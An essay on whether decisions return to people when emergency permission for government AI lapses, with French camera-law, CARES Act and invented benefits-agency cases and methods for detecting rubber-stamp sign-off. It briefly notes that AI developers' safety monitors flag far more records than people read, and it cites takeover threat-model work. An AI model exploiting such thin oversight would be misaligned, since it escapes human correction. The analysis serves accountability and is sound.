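# When Emergency Permission to Use AI Expires: Checking Whether Decisions Return to People

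## Legal expiry and actual return: the two things to check

In an emergency, governments often allow officials to do things that the ordinary rules forbid, and some of these temporary permissions now cover artificial intelligence (AI). A regulator may let hospitals use a diagnostic program before the usual tests are complete, or a legislature may let software decide benefit claims that civil servants used to decide. These permissions usually expire on a date known in advance. The law changes when they expire, but the staff, procedures, data systems and contracts that an agency has built around the AI stay the same until somebody changes them. Anyone who has to hand the decisions back to people, or judge whether an agency has done so, therefore has to check both whether the legal permission has ended and whether people are making the decisions again.

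### Emergency authority and how it ends

Emergency authority is temporary legal permission that a government or legislature grants because of a crisis to do what ordinary rules do not allow. The usual way to create it is to declare a state of emergency. Such a declaration can involve changes to ordinary laws, special emergency legislation, or a looser reading of existing law by judges, according to *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (2020). In the United States, the governor of every state and territory can declare an emergency and suspend laws that would slow the response (Campbell, Oyefolu and colleagues, *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, 2026).

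Emergency permission for AI already exists. During the Covid-19 pandemic the US Food and Drug Administration gave emergency authorisation to three screening devices that used machine learning, according to *Blazing the trail for innovative tuberculosis diagnostics*. The European Union has written a general version into law. Normally the supplier of a "high-risk" AI system, meaning one for a sensitive use such as policing or welfare, must complete a check called a conformity assessment before the system is used. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 46*, a national authority may allow a particular system into use before that check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, and only for a limited period. In urgent cases police and civil protection bodies may start using a system before they apply for authorisation. If the authority refuses, they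 must stop at once and discard everything the system produced. The article has no matching rule for an authorisation that is granted and later expires. It also covers only testing, so it does not settle whether the AI or an official makes the final decision.

(Emergency powers *over* AI are a different matter. Two US bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would let cabinet secretaries exercise emergency authority over AI, which is nearly the reverse of a permission to use it.)

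Expiry is the moment the legal permission ends, whether by a fixed date, a declaration that the emergency is over, or a withdrawal. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Germany's constitution, for example, puts such a limit on the extraordinary powers that soldiers and other security forces may use in a pandemic, according to DCAF's *Sunset provision prevents abuse of power in the context of emergency legislation*. The French law on AI analysis of camera footage around the 2024 Olympics also included an end date. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that public bodies adopt a sunset clause whenever they bring in AI that makes decisions about people.

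Emergency powers have a poor record of ending on time. In *Permanent Emergency*, McCarthy Johnson calls this the "exit problem" and notes that constitutions set out in detail who may declare an emergency and how, but include little about how it ends. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and kept renewing it until 2017. Just before it lapsed, Parliament made several of its measures permanent, including restrictions on movement without a warrant and the forced closure of religious establishments. Israel has renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Sunset clauses are the standard remedy, but the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD) regards them as only as good as the reviews of the emergency law that accompany them.

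All of this is about whether the *law* lapses. An article in *Prospect* on Covid-19 legislation says that sunset clauses can make emergency measures temporary "in law". But a clause can work perfectly and still leave open who decides cases after the law expires.

### Delegation and reversion

Delegation means that an AI system settles a decision, no matter who signs it. Reversion means that the decision actually returns to people who can make it without the AI.

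The words "in fact" matter most in the definition of delegation because a person can sign a decision without controlling it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this in 1997. They separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies these terms to workplaces with AI. Real authority tends to go to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) therefore argues that if an AI system chooses which options managers see and how the trade-offs look, it can acquire real authority while they keep the right to sign.

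European data protection law makes the same distinction. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to the prevailing view, described in Weitzenboeck (2021), *Simplification of Administrative Procedures through Fully Automated Decision-Making*, a decision falls outside that class only if a person has the authority and competence to change it. Even then, a decision that formally belongs to a person counts as fully automated if that person did not actively assess the result before it became final. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, has a similar test. The approver must be able to inspect the evidence and override the recommendation and, in a useful addition, to ask for further checks.

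These tests leave some cases unclear. A caseworker who reads the AI's summary, opens one document and agrees has done some work, but reasonable people will disagree about whether that counts as deciding. Reversion requires more than European law does, because a caseworker who can override the AI may still be unable to decide the claim when the AI is off.

### Permission against practice

Setting the legal question against the practical one gives four possible situations.

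| | The AI in fact decides | People in fact decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission in force** | Authorised delegation: the arrangement the emergency law was meant to allow | Unused permission: the agency never handed the decisions over, or has already taken them back |
| **Permission expired** | Continued delegation: the law has changed and the practice has not | Reversion: the decisions have returned to people |

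Expiry moves an agency from the upper row to the lower one automatically. Moving from the left column to the right, by returning decisions to people, takes work. That work is best done before expiry, while the agency may still legally use the AI if people struggle.

One agency can occupy several cells. Norway's benefits agency, Nav, fully automates decisions on some applications in six areas, including unemployment benefit, child benefit and retirement pension. It does this under ordinary legislation, so the permission has no expiry date. Because people still decide the other applications, the table needs a separate entry for each type of decision, and often the accurate entry is a share of cases.

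The lower left cell is the one that matters here, because the AI is still deciding after its permission has expired, when most people would assume it had stopped. The agency may still be acting lawfully, since some other legal basis may have replaced the emergency one, and the AI may be deciding well.

### An invented benefits agency

A worked example makes the forms of this easier to see. The agency and all its figures are invented.

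A benefits agency has 200 caseworkers who each decide 100 claims a month, enough to handle all 20,000 claims that arrive. During a crisis, an emergency law lets an AI system decide claims for 12 months. By the time the law expires, claims have risen to 24,000 a month and stayed there, and the number of caseworkers has fallen to 60 because the agency has moved some to other work and not replaced those who left.

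The 60 remaining caseworkers, working at their old pace, can decide 6,000 of the 24,000 claims that arrive each month. If the agency switches off the AI without adding staff, the other 18,000 will go undecided. Deciding every claim by hand would take 240 caseworkers, so even the original staff of 200 would fall 4,000 claims short each month. The agency is in a state of operational dependence, meaning it cannot do the work to an acceptable standard without the AI, and this can happen without anyone there intending it.

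If the AI is still on, the agency can stay in the lower left cell in three ways. The simplest is to keep using the AI openly, so that it still decides claims and the letters go out as before. Ending the AI's legal authority does not stop the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that make contracts with one another, makes the same distinction. Revocation ends an agent's legal authority and settles the status of whatever it does next, but the agent may keep running. The proposal therefore relies on the other party's software to refuse any agent whose credentials are known to be revoked. A person claiming a benefit has no such safeguard, and may be unable to tell from the letter whether a person or the AI made the decision.

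Open use is easy to find, but nominal sign-off, where a person signs an AI decision without examining it independently, is harder to detect. If the 60 caseworkers sign all 24,000 decisions, each signs 400 a month, four times the old workload. Over twenty eight-hour days, that leaves 24 minutes a claim, down from 96. Twenty-four minutes may be plenty for a simple claim, so the figure justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that sign-off is nominal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers at AI developers who face so much AI output that they must either rubber-stamp it or pass the review to more AI. At Anthropic, by the company's own figures, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Those safety reviews are very different from benefit claims, but in both settings the volume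 of AI output can limit how much people examine.

In supplier replacement, an agency cancels its contract, announces that the emergency system has gone, and buys another AI system to make the same decision. The announcement is true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the decision has returned to people. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, raises the same question of whether people or another AI system took over the work.

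Switching the AI off and letting claims pile up does not belong with these three. The 6,000 claims that caseworkers decide each month have reverted to people. The other 18,000 have no decision, which may be worse for someone waiting for money than a decision by machine. That backlog gives an agency a strong reason to turn the system back on.

### What holds a delegation in place

Delegation is not in itself a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who are concerned with far larger stakes than benefit claims, make the point that people may still hold effective decision rights, have a replacement available, and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. Four things can take those away from an agency like the invented one:

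- Staff: too few people remain to decide the cases, or those who remain have lost the practice.
- Manual procedures: the guidance, forms and training that people once worked from are out of date or gone.
- Data systems: the agency now collects and stores its records in a form that suits the AI and that a caseworker cannot easily use.
- Contracts: notice periods, fees or the supplier's hold on data and software make it slow or expensive to leave.

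Any one of these may be enough, and repairing three of them can achieve little if the fourth stays broken. Continued use is lock-in when the cost of repair keeps the AI in place and the organisation would not choose the AI if it were starting afresh. Operational dependence alone is a weaker condition, since the agency might look at its 24,000 claims and choose the AI again. It would then need ordinary permission to use it.

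### What kind of evidence exists

No published study appears to have followed an emergency grant of AI authority until it expired and then checked who made the decisions, though a small or local study could have been missed. The nearest research includes Weitzenboeck's survey of the Norwegian laws that permit automated decisions, but it leaves out statutes and regulations due to lapse by the end of 2021, such as those on pandemic subsidies, which would have been informative. Campbell and colleagues make post-emergency evaluation the last of six phases in their plan for AI in public health crises, but the plan is a proposal and has no results. Evidence on whether decisions return to people therefore has to come from four related subjects.

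The closest comparison is with AI systems that were withdrawn. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, built timelines for 40 systems that critics wanted gone, 24 of which their owners abandoned. One was an algorithm that set home-care hours for disabled people in Arkansas on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. After it cut many people's hours, one of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to assessment by people. The state dropped it three years later, after a court ruled against it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found 91 cases of abandonment in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, 77 of them after the system was already in use.

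Both studies examine why organisations drop AI, not how well people then took over the work. Chappidi and Singh also excluded systems that their owners later reinstated. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a system reinstated because people could not cope is a failed reversion, so their 91 cases cannot show how often that happens. Most of these systems were dropped after complaints or visible harm. An emergency system may have worked fairly well and have nobody campaigning against it when its permission expires, so I expect the pressure to keep it to be stronger.

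The second body of evidence comes from temporary laws, and it is thinner than their long history suggests. Bar‐Siman‐Tov (2018) complained that there were few empirical studies of how temporary legislation is used in practice. Cases such as France and Israel show what legislatures do as an end date approaches, but very little about what happens inside an agency afterwards.

The other two sources are outages and studies of skill. An outage forces people to work without a system and without warning, which tests staff and manual procedures together. However, everyone involved expects the system back within hours or days and can put off hard cases until then. Skill studies measure how well people perform a task without automation after working with it for some time. They isolate staff ability, usually for one task at a time, and don't cover missing forms, converted records or the contract.

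## Establishing exactly what has expired

Anyone checking whether decisions have returned to people should start with the legal text, because an emergency permission is often several permissions that end on different days. A law that lets an agency decide cases with AI may come with an order that lets it hold extra data, a grant that pays for the system and a contract with the supplier. Decisions the AI made under these permissions may also stand for years after they end.

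### Reading the permission at its end

The relevant version of a temporary law is the one in force on its last day. Legislatures often amend these laws shortly before they lapse, so the original text may contain a date that no longer applies.

When a power ends may also depend on an event. Some powers last until a set time after a declaration of emergency ends, so a reader has to find out when the declaration ended. Others last only while a minister maintains a formal finding that conditions require them.

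The next step is to write down what the permission allowed that ordinary law did not, because only that expires. It can be narrow. The French law on AI and camera footage at the 2024 Olympics, for example, covered only real-time analysis. Ordinary French law already let investigators run similar software on recorded footage and let towns use it to count passers-by, as the data protection authority, CNIL, explains in *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024). After the Olympic permission lapsed, a town could still use the software lawfully for one purpose and unlawfully for another, so an inspector who finds it installed cannot tell from that alone whether anyone is breaking the law.

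Five things can end separately, and the answers are usually in different documents.

| What may end | What to find out | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to make new decisions | Whether the AI may decide a case that arrives tomorrow | The emergency law or order, with every amendment |
| Validity of decisions already made | Whether they stand, and for how long | A saving clause or, without one, legal opinions and court rulings |
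| Permission to hold data | Whether the agency may keep and use what it collected | Data orders, privacy notices, retention schedules |
| Funding | Who pays for the AI, and for the staff who would replace it | Budgets and grant terms |
| Contract | How long the supplier must provide the system and the agency must pay | The contract and its extensions |

The invented benefits agency shows how far apart the dates can fall. Its emergency law ends on 31 March. The AI's last awards run for a year, so some people will receive money based on an AI decision until the following March. The data order lets the agency keep claimants' bank records until September, and the grant pays for the system until June. The agency signed a three-year contract when the 12-month law began, so it owes the supplier two more years of fees. On 1 April the AI has no permission to decide anything, but the agency still has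 a working system, the data to run it and three months of funding.

Data permissions often have their own expiry dates, as the pandemic notices on patient data in England's National Health Service did, and a contract ends under its own termination rules. If the data permission ends before the deadline for appeals, the agency may have to delete the records it needs to reconsider the AI's decisions.

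A reader should also look for a later law that renewed or replaced the permission. The search should use the number of the amended article, because the later law's title may not show the connection. French legislators tried to extend the camera permission in a law on transport security, then in one on the 2030 Winter Games, then in one on everyday public order.

### Saving clauses

A saving clause keeps past acts, pending cases or existing obligations valid after a power ends. The National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs emergencies declared by US presidents, has a much-used example in section 1622 of title 50 of the US Code. An emergency ends when Congress enacts a joint resolution to that effect or when the president proclaims its end. It also ends on its anniversary, unless the president has published a renewal notice in the 90 days before. Officials must then stop using the powers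 that depended on the emergency. Under the section, the ending does not affect:

- action already taken, or a proceeding still pending on the end date;
- action or proceedings based on something a person did before that date;
- rights and duties that had matured, or penalties that people had incurred, before that date.

Suppose the benefits agency's emergency law had the same clause. A claim the AI approved on 30 March would stay approved, and a claimant awarded benefits for a year would keep receiving them. The agency could still pursue someone who lied on a form in February, even though the power it was using then had expired.

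Pending claims are harder. If a claim takes a month to decide, about 24,000 are waiting when the law expires. The clause preserves those claims, but it is much less clear whether it lets the AI finish deciding them. On a narrow reading, claimants keep their place in the queue, but a person must now decide their claims. On a broad reading, each proceeding continues as it began, including the use of AI. The narrow reading fits better with the order to stop using emergency powers. However, the agency has a strong reason to prefer the broad one, because its 60 caseworkers would need four months to clear the queue even if they took no new claims.

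A drafter can prevent this argument with one sentence that sets a last date for any AI decision, including decisions on claims lodged earlier. If that sentence is missing, a checker should ask how many cases were pending on the day the permission expired, and who or what decided each one.

A saving clause protects bad decisions along with good ones. If the AI decided every claim for 12 months, at least 240,000 of its decisions remain valid on the day after expiry, including any wrongful refusals. Returning new claims to caseworkers does not help the people the AI wrongly refused, though an appeal or a review of old cases might.

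### Home confinement after the CARES Act

US federal prisons had to work out what the end of an emergency power meant without a saving clause written for it. The Bureau of Prisons, which runs them, may normally let a prisoner serve at home only the last 10 percent of a sentence or the last six months, whichever is shorter. Section 12003 of the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, let the Bureau's director lengthen that maximum during a "covered emergency period", which would end 30 days after the Covid-19 national emergency ended. The director could use this power only if the Attorney General found that emergency conditions would materially affect the Bureau's work, and William Barr did so in April 2020.

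PATTERN, a scoring algorithm that the Justice Department developed under the First Step Act of 2018, helped to choose which prisoners went home. It estimates how likely a prisoner is to reoffend and assigns one of four risk levels. In a memorandum of 26 March 2020, Barr told the Bureau to weigh the score together with the prisoner's age and health, conduct in prison, security level, offence and release plan, and not to give priority to anyone who scored above the minimum level. Staff made the placements, so the decision was not fully delegated to the algorithm, but a higher score could deny a prisoner priority whatever else was in the file.

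On 15 January 2021, when several thousand people were at home under this power, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Bureau would have to recall them once the emergency period ended, unless they qualified for home confinement under the ordinary rules. Federal agencies treat the office's opinions as binding. On 21 December 2021, under a new administration, the office concluded that the Bureau could let them stay at home, although Congress had not amended the section in between.

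The two opinions differ on what the time limit applied to. In January the lawyers treated home confinement as something the Bureau keeps doing and needs authority for throughout. Once the emergency period ended, the ordinary maximum would apply again, and a prisoner with years left to serve would be over it. In December the lawyers treated the lengthening as a single act, complete when the director performed it, so the end of the period stopped new extensions and left existing ones alone. Congress plainly meant the power to be temporary, which supports the January reading. But it wrote no instruction to bring anyone back, and such an instruction is a lot to infer, given its consequences for people who had kept to the rules.

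The Justice Department put the December reading into a regulation in April 2023. The national emergency ended on 10 April, and the covered period ended 30 days later, on 10 May. After that, the Bureau could not lengthen anyone's home confinement under the Act, but people already at home could remain there. This ended one use of PATTERN, but the tool had no end date, since the First Step Act is permanent law and the Bureau also uses the score for other purposes.

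The same ambiguity would affect any emergency AI decision with a continuing effect. Unlike a one-off payment, a licence, a monthly benefit, a place on a waiting list or a risk flag in a police file goes on affecting somebody after the decision is made, so a reader has to ask whether the legal permission covered only the moment of decision or everything that follows. It helps to ask early. Both opinions came out more than a year before the power ended, which left time for a regulation. It also helps to note which legal opinion an agency is relying on and its date, because a later one may reach the opposite conclusion.

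### The French camera law, 2023 to 2026

France has an unusually full public record of a temporary AI permission that lapsed and then came back. The reason for it was an event, the Paris Olympics, though the risk it addressed was mainly terrorism. Four periods follow from the successive laws:

| Period | Legal position of real-time analysis |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 to 31 March 2025 | Allowed as a trial, at sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk |
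| 1 April 2025 to 20 March 2026 | No permission |
| From 20 March 2026 | Allowed again on largely the same terms, until 31 December 2027 |
| From August 2026 | Allowed in more places, until 31 December 2030 |

Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 let algorithms analyse images from security cameras and drones in real time and alert the person watching the screens. Only the national police, the gendarmerie, fire services, municipal police and the security staff of the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport network RATP could use the algorithms. *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), the Senate's review of the trial, lists the safeguards. The law banned facial recognition and any link to other databases. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each deployment for at most a month at a time. No alert could be the sole basis for a decision about an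 individual or for a prosecution.

How much the AI decided under such rules is debatable. The Comité d'évaluation, which the law created to evaluate the trial, regarded the software purely as an aid to people (*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images*, 2025). But it also reported that SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. With so few people watching, the software largely determines which images anyone sees. Operators still decide how to respond to alerts, but no one makes a decision about images that don't trigger one.

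A decree fixed the eight events that the software could look for. The results varied a great deal from one to the next, according to the Senate review and to Riotton (2025), in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux*, a later report to the National Assembly:

| Event | Performance in the trial |
|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory |
| Person or vehicle moving the wrong way | Broadly satisfactory |
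| Too dense a crowd | Broadly satisfactory |
| Crowd movement | Uncertain, with very few alerts |
| Abandoned object | Uneven; SNCF counted 62% false alarms |
| Weapon | Uneven; only the city of Cannes tested it |
| Outbreak of fire | Very poor; the software mistook headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for flames |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor |

The two reports disagree on crowd movement, which Riotton puts among the successes. The trial was small. Four users (the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and Cannes) deployed the software 47 times at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras, for about €0.9 million. Outside the 29 days of the Games, few deployments lasted more than two or three days. The Comité d'évaluation also had trouble counting the events that the software missed. Missed events matter at least as much as false alarms if people have stopped looking at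 the other screens.

The alerts led to very little action. Dumont and de La Gontrie count one intervention on the ground by the Paris police and seven by SNCF. They attribute this partly to the Games, when so many officers were on the streets that the software had little to add, and they argue that an alert can help an operator even if nobody is sent out. They conclude that the results were too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system. All four users wanted to keep it, or at least to prolong the trial. The committee found that the trial had not infringed civil liberties and left politicians to decide whether to abandon it, prolong it or make it permanent.

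The evaluation reached Parliament on 27 January 2025, only nine weeks before the permission ended. Legislators amended a transport security bill to extend the permission until 1 March 2027. On 24 April the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws before they take effect, struck out the amendment because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited this ruling in a later challenge. Riotton stresses that the ruling was procedural and did not settle the merits. The permission had expired 24 days before the ruling, so there would have been a short gap even if the Council had upheld the extension.

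### Did the cameras stop?

The legal gap lasted almost a year, and the public documents do not show whether anyone used real-time analysis during it. Riotton, writing in December 2025, reports that the trial ended on 31 March and did not continue. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), two deputies who opposed the cameras, give the same end date in *Amendement n° CL513*. Both sources describe the legal trial, and neither reports that anyone inspected the control rooms afterwards, switched off the software or removed it. The CNIL carried out nine checks on the trial, but the Senate had already counted them in February 2025, before the permission expired.

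The evidence about towns outside the trial is better, and it gives some reason for doubt. In 2024 the CNIL inspected eight communes and found cameras with analysis software in all of them. Some uses, such as traffic statistics, were lawful, but others, such as automatic detection of illegal parking or of people gathering, were in principle forbidden. The CNIL gave six of the eight communes formal notice to end breaches. In the same round of inspections, it found no real-time use by the Interior Ministry's own services.

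For the gap itself, there is only an allegation. In the debate recorded in Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), a deputy opposed to the cameras claimed that some towns had already acquired such systems in breach of the law. That would not prove the towns were using them. Still, Dumont and de La Gontrie note that transport operators and local authorities were using this kind of software before 2023, when its legality was uncertain, so the lack of permission had not stopped everyone from using it.

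Better documents probably exist. Each lawful deployment needed a prefect's order, so it would be easy to check whether prefects issued any between April 2025 and March 2026. Finding none would show only that nobody had official approval. The software's logs would show whether it was running, and invoices from Wintics and Videtics, the two companies whose products the users tried, would show whether anyone was still paying for it. An agency that wants to prove it stopped using the software should keep the orders, logs and invoices.

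### Revival and widening

The law on the 2030 Winter Games revived the permission. The Senate gave its final approval on 5 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026), and the law is dated 20 March. The revived trial was to end on 31 December 2027, more than two years before the Games. Riotton explains that the French constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited purpose and time, but admits that the mismatch makes the trial look unconnected to the Games. The government was to report on the results by 30 September 2027.

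An article in a wide-ranging public order bill known as RIPOST proposed widening the trial and extending it again, until the end of 2030. Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) lists the article for debate on 20 May, two months after the revival. In June a committee of the Assembly adopted an amendment by K/Bidi and Faucillon deleting the article. The government restored it in July with Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026), which the Assembly adopted.

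Besides setting a later end date, the restored article covered events of any kind, such as an international summit, whereas the 2023 law had covered only sporting, recreational and cultural ones. It also added buildings and public places that the interior minister would list as at risk, either permanently or in exceptional circumstances. Authorisations for events would still last a month. Those for places at exceptional risk could last three months and be renewed, and those for places permanently at risk could last as long as the authorisation for the cameras. The amendment also moved the deadline for the evaluation from 2027 to 2030, so Parliament prolonged the trial before receiving the report meant to inform that choice.

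The government's argument for this was that the evaluators had complained of too few events and too little time, the Senate's review had recommended wider use, and a longer trial in more places should produce better evidence. But the same reasoning would justify extending any trial with unclear results, however many times it had run before.

A joint committee of the two chambers settled the final text, which the Assembly took up on 21 July, according to Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026). The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The camera provisions survived as article 50. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net points out in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that authorisations of up to three months, renewable without limit, could in practice become almost permanent.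 It also asks which companies will supply the software and whether the evaluation committee will return. The question about companies is the more useful one for anyone trying to follow a supplier from one permission to the next.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023), two months before the original law, the deputy Ugo Bernalicis predicted that the government would seek to keep the cameras after the trial, arguing that everyone on the ground said they worked. He was right about what the users would say, but he expected a permanent law, and so far France has had only longer trials.

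### How often emergency measures are renewed

Good figures on renewal are scarce, and the best-known ones come from the United States. The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* cites a 2019 count by Elizabeth Goitein, a legal scholar, of 30 national emergencies in force, many of them decades old. A later Congressional Research Service report put the number at 37. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force after more than 40 annual renewals.

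These numbers count the emergencies in force on a given day. A renewal rate would also have to include the emergencies that presidents declared and allowed to lapse, so counting only those still in force makes renewal look more common than it is. The numbers also cover declarations, not whether a particular power under a declaration is in use, which is what matters here. An old emergency can remain in force mainly to support sanctions on one country.

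The evidence for France is a warning, with no count of how often temporary measures are kept. In *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, observed that security measures first introduced for exceptional circumstances or terrorism are multiplying, and that legislators later make them permanent or extend them in stages. The opinion is dated 19 March 2026, the day before the camera trial came back into law. The trial fits the pattern, as Parliament voted to extend it three times in under 18 months and two of those extensions took effect. But it is a single, conspicuous measure that people write about precisely because it kept returning.

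An American emergency continues if the president, who usually has the most use for the powers, publishes a notice. The French trial needed a new law for each extension, and a procedural mistake stopped it for a year. The Miller Center essay proposes something closer to the French arrangement for the United States, under which a declaration would lapse 60 days into the next session of Congress unless Congress acted to continue it. Permission would then be more likely to expire on time, but agencies would also be more likely to lose it suddenly when a renewal they had counted on failed at the last moment. Their staff would need to be ready to decide cases by hand before the vote.

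## Finding out who makes the decision after expiry

Once the law no longer lets an AI decide, an agency that keeps the system running will normally have a person sign each decision. The signature is easy to check, but it does not show that the signer formed their own view. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical work, points out that a recorded human acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct either.

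To tell a real decision from a nominal sign-off, a checker has to look at how officials work. The most practical things to examine are the order of work, the time spent per case, how often officials overrule the AI, and whether the outcomes change when someone decides a sample of cases again without the AI's answer. The agency's case system may already record the first three, but the last takes staff time.

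A checker should also establish which cases reach a person. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends on which AI outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. If caseworkers receive only the claims that the AI marks as doubtful, the AI alone decides the rest. Figures from the reviewed claims would then overstate people's role in the agency's decisions.

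### What the official sees first

If a caseworker reads a file and enters a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer, the agency has a record of what the caseworker thought and can count how often they changed their mind. If the caseworker sees the AI's answer first and makes the same decision, the agency can't tell whether they reasoned to that result or simply adopted it. For this reason, *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a workplace experiment in which people judged images with AI advice, had participants choose before they saw the recommendation.

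In recent experiments that used this order, people rarely abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. At this threshold the advice did slightly more harm than good, since the change corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all assessments, and a larger share of those in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

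*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

These low rates come from people who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They may not hold for a caseworker who opens a claim and finds the AI's decision already filled in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists making an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation among the known remedies for over-reliance, so having people decide first may reduce reliance as well as make it measurable.

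A caseworker may record a token initial opinion in seconds, just to unlock the next screen. That opinion is also not fully independent if the AI wrote the summary or chose which documents the caseworker read. The best way to check is to sit beside a caseworker and watch what appears on the screen, and when.

### Time per case

The benefits agency's 60 caseworkers have 24 minutes for each claim they sign, down from 96 before the emergency, so they cannot be doing all the work they did before on every claim.

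The average doesn't show what caseworkers are doing instead. They might spend the full 96 minutes on 3,000 difficult claims and just under 14 minutes on each of the other 21,000. People could then be deciding the hard claims while the AI decides the easy ones. A checker therefore needs the spread of times for each type of claim. The checker also needs to know how caseworkers used the old 96 minutes. If they spent 70 of them collecting records and copying figures, and software now does that, 24 minutes leaves almost as much time for judgement as before.

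Officials can also decide quickly without AI. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued usually does not respond and the court can rule for the creditor by default. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. The study's trained reviewers took 14.1 minutes. They re-examined 188 granted cases and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct first. An agency's decisions from before the emergency may be just as poor, so a checker should not treat them as a standard of accuracy.

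How long a file was open is most useful for ruling out a fresh decision. Nobody can decide a 50-page claim afresh in three minutes, but an hour doesn't prove that someone did, since a claim can stay open on a screen through lunch. Staff who know that managers are timing them can also leave files open on purpose.

A log of which documents the signer opened is harder to fake and more informative. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking mathematically and tests the model in a small experiment on drafts with planted errors. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing a wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked. When 30% of drafts were wrong but the reviewer had been told 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When the reviewer knew the true rate, they looked something up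 in every review. The experiment is too small and artificial to predict how caseworkers behave, but it is a reason to ask what managers have told staff about the AI's accuracy.

### How often officials overrule the AI

A low overrule rate is the figure that critics of an agency are most likely to quote, and it is ambiguous. The rate depends on three quantities that nobody observes directly: the share of the AI's answers that are wrong (*e*), the share of those wrong answers that staff correct (*d*), and the share of right answers that staff mistakenly overturn (*f*):

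overrule rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different offices can produce the same rate. In each of these three, staff overrule the AI on 480 of 24,000 claims, or 2%:

| | Wrong AI answers | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful staff | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate AI, staff who miss most errors | 2,400 | 480 | 0 | 1,920 |
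| Accurate AI, staff who overrule the wrong claims | 480 | 0 | 480 | 960 |

A disagreement rate of zero is more revealing than a low one, because people who decide independently do not always agree. Worledge and colleagues' reviewers all used the same written guidelines, but before their answers were combined, agreement between them ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the legal requirement. Caseworkers who form their own views would therefore sometimes disagree even with a faultless AI. If 60 caseworkers sign 24,000 claims without one disagreement, most of them are very likely not forming a view.

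High override rates are easier to interpret, but they are evidence only that people decide independently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a risk assessment tool, 70% of the time, and other studies that also found frequent overrides. Judges are willing to disagree with a score, but it is less clear whether they should. One study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, while another found longer sentences for Black defendants in a pattern that suggests bias may drive some of the overrides.

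The design of the form affects the overrule rate too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held more favourable views of AI. If a caseworker can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, the overrule rate will probably be too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a written reason whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees.

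An agency can measure *d* directly by planting errors. It copies old claims, attaches a wrong AI answer to each and mixes the copies into the queue, making sure that no decision on a copy reaches a claimant. The share of these errors that staff catch is a fair estimate of *d*, provided they do not know which claims are copies.

### Deciding a sample again without the AI

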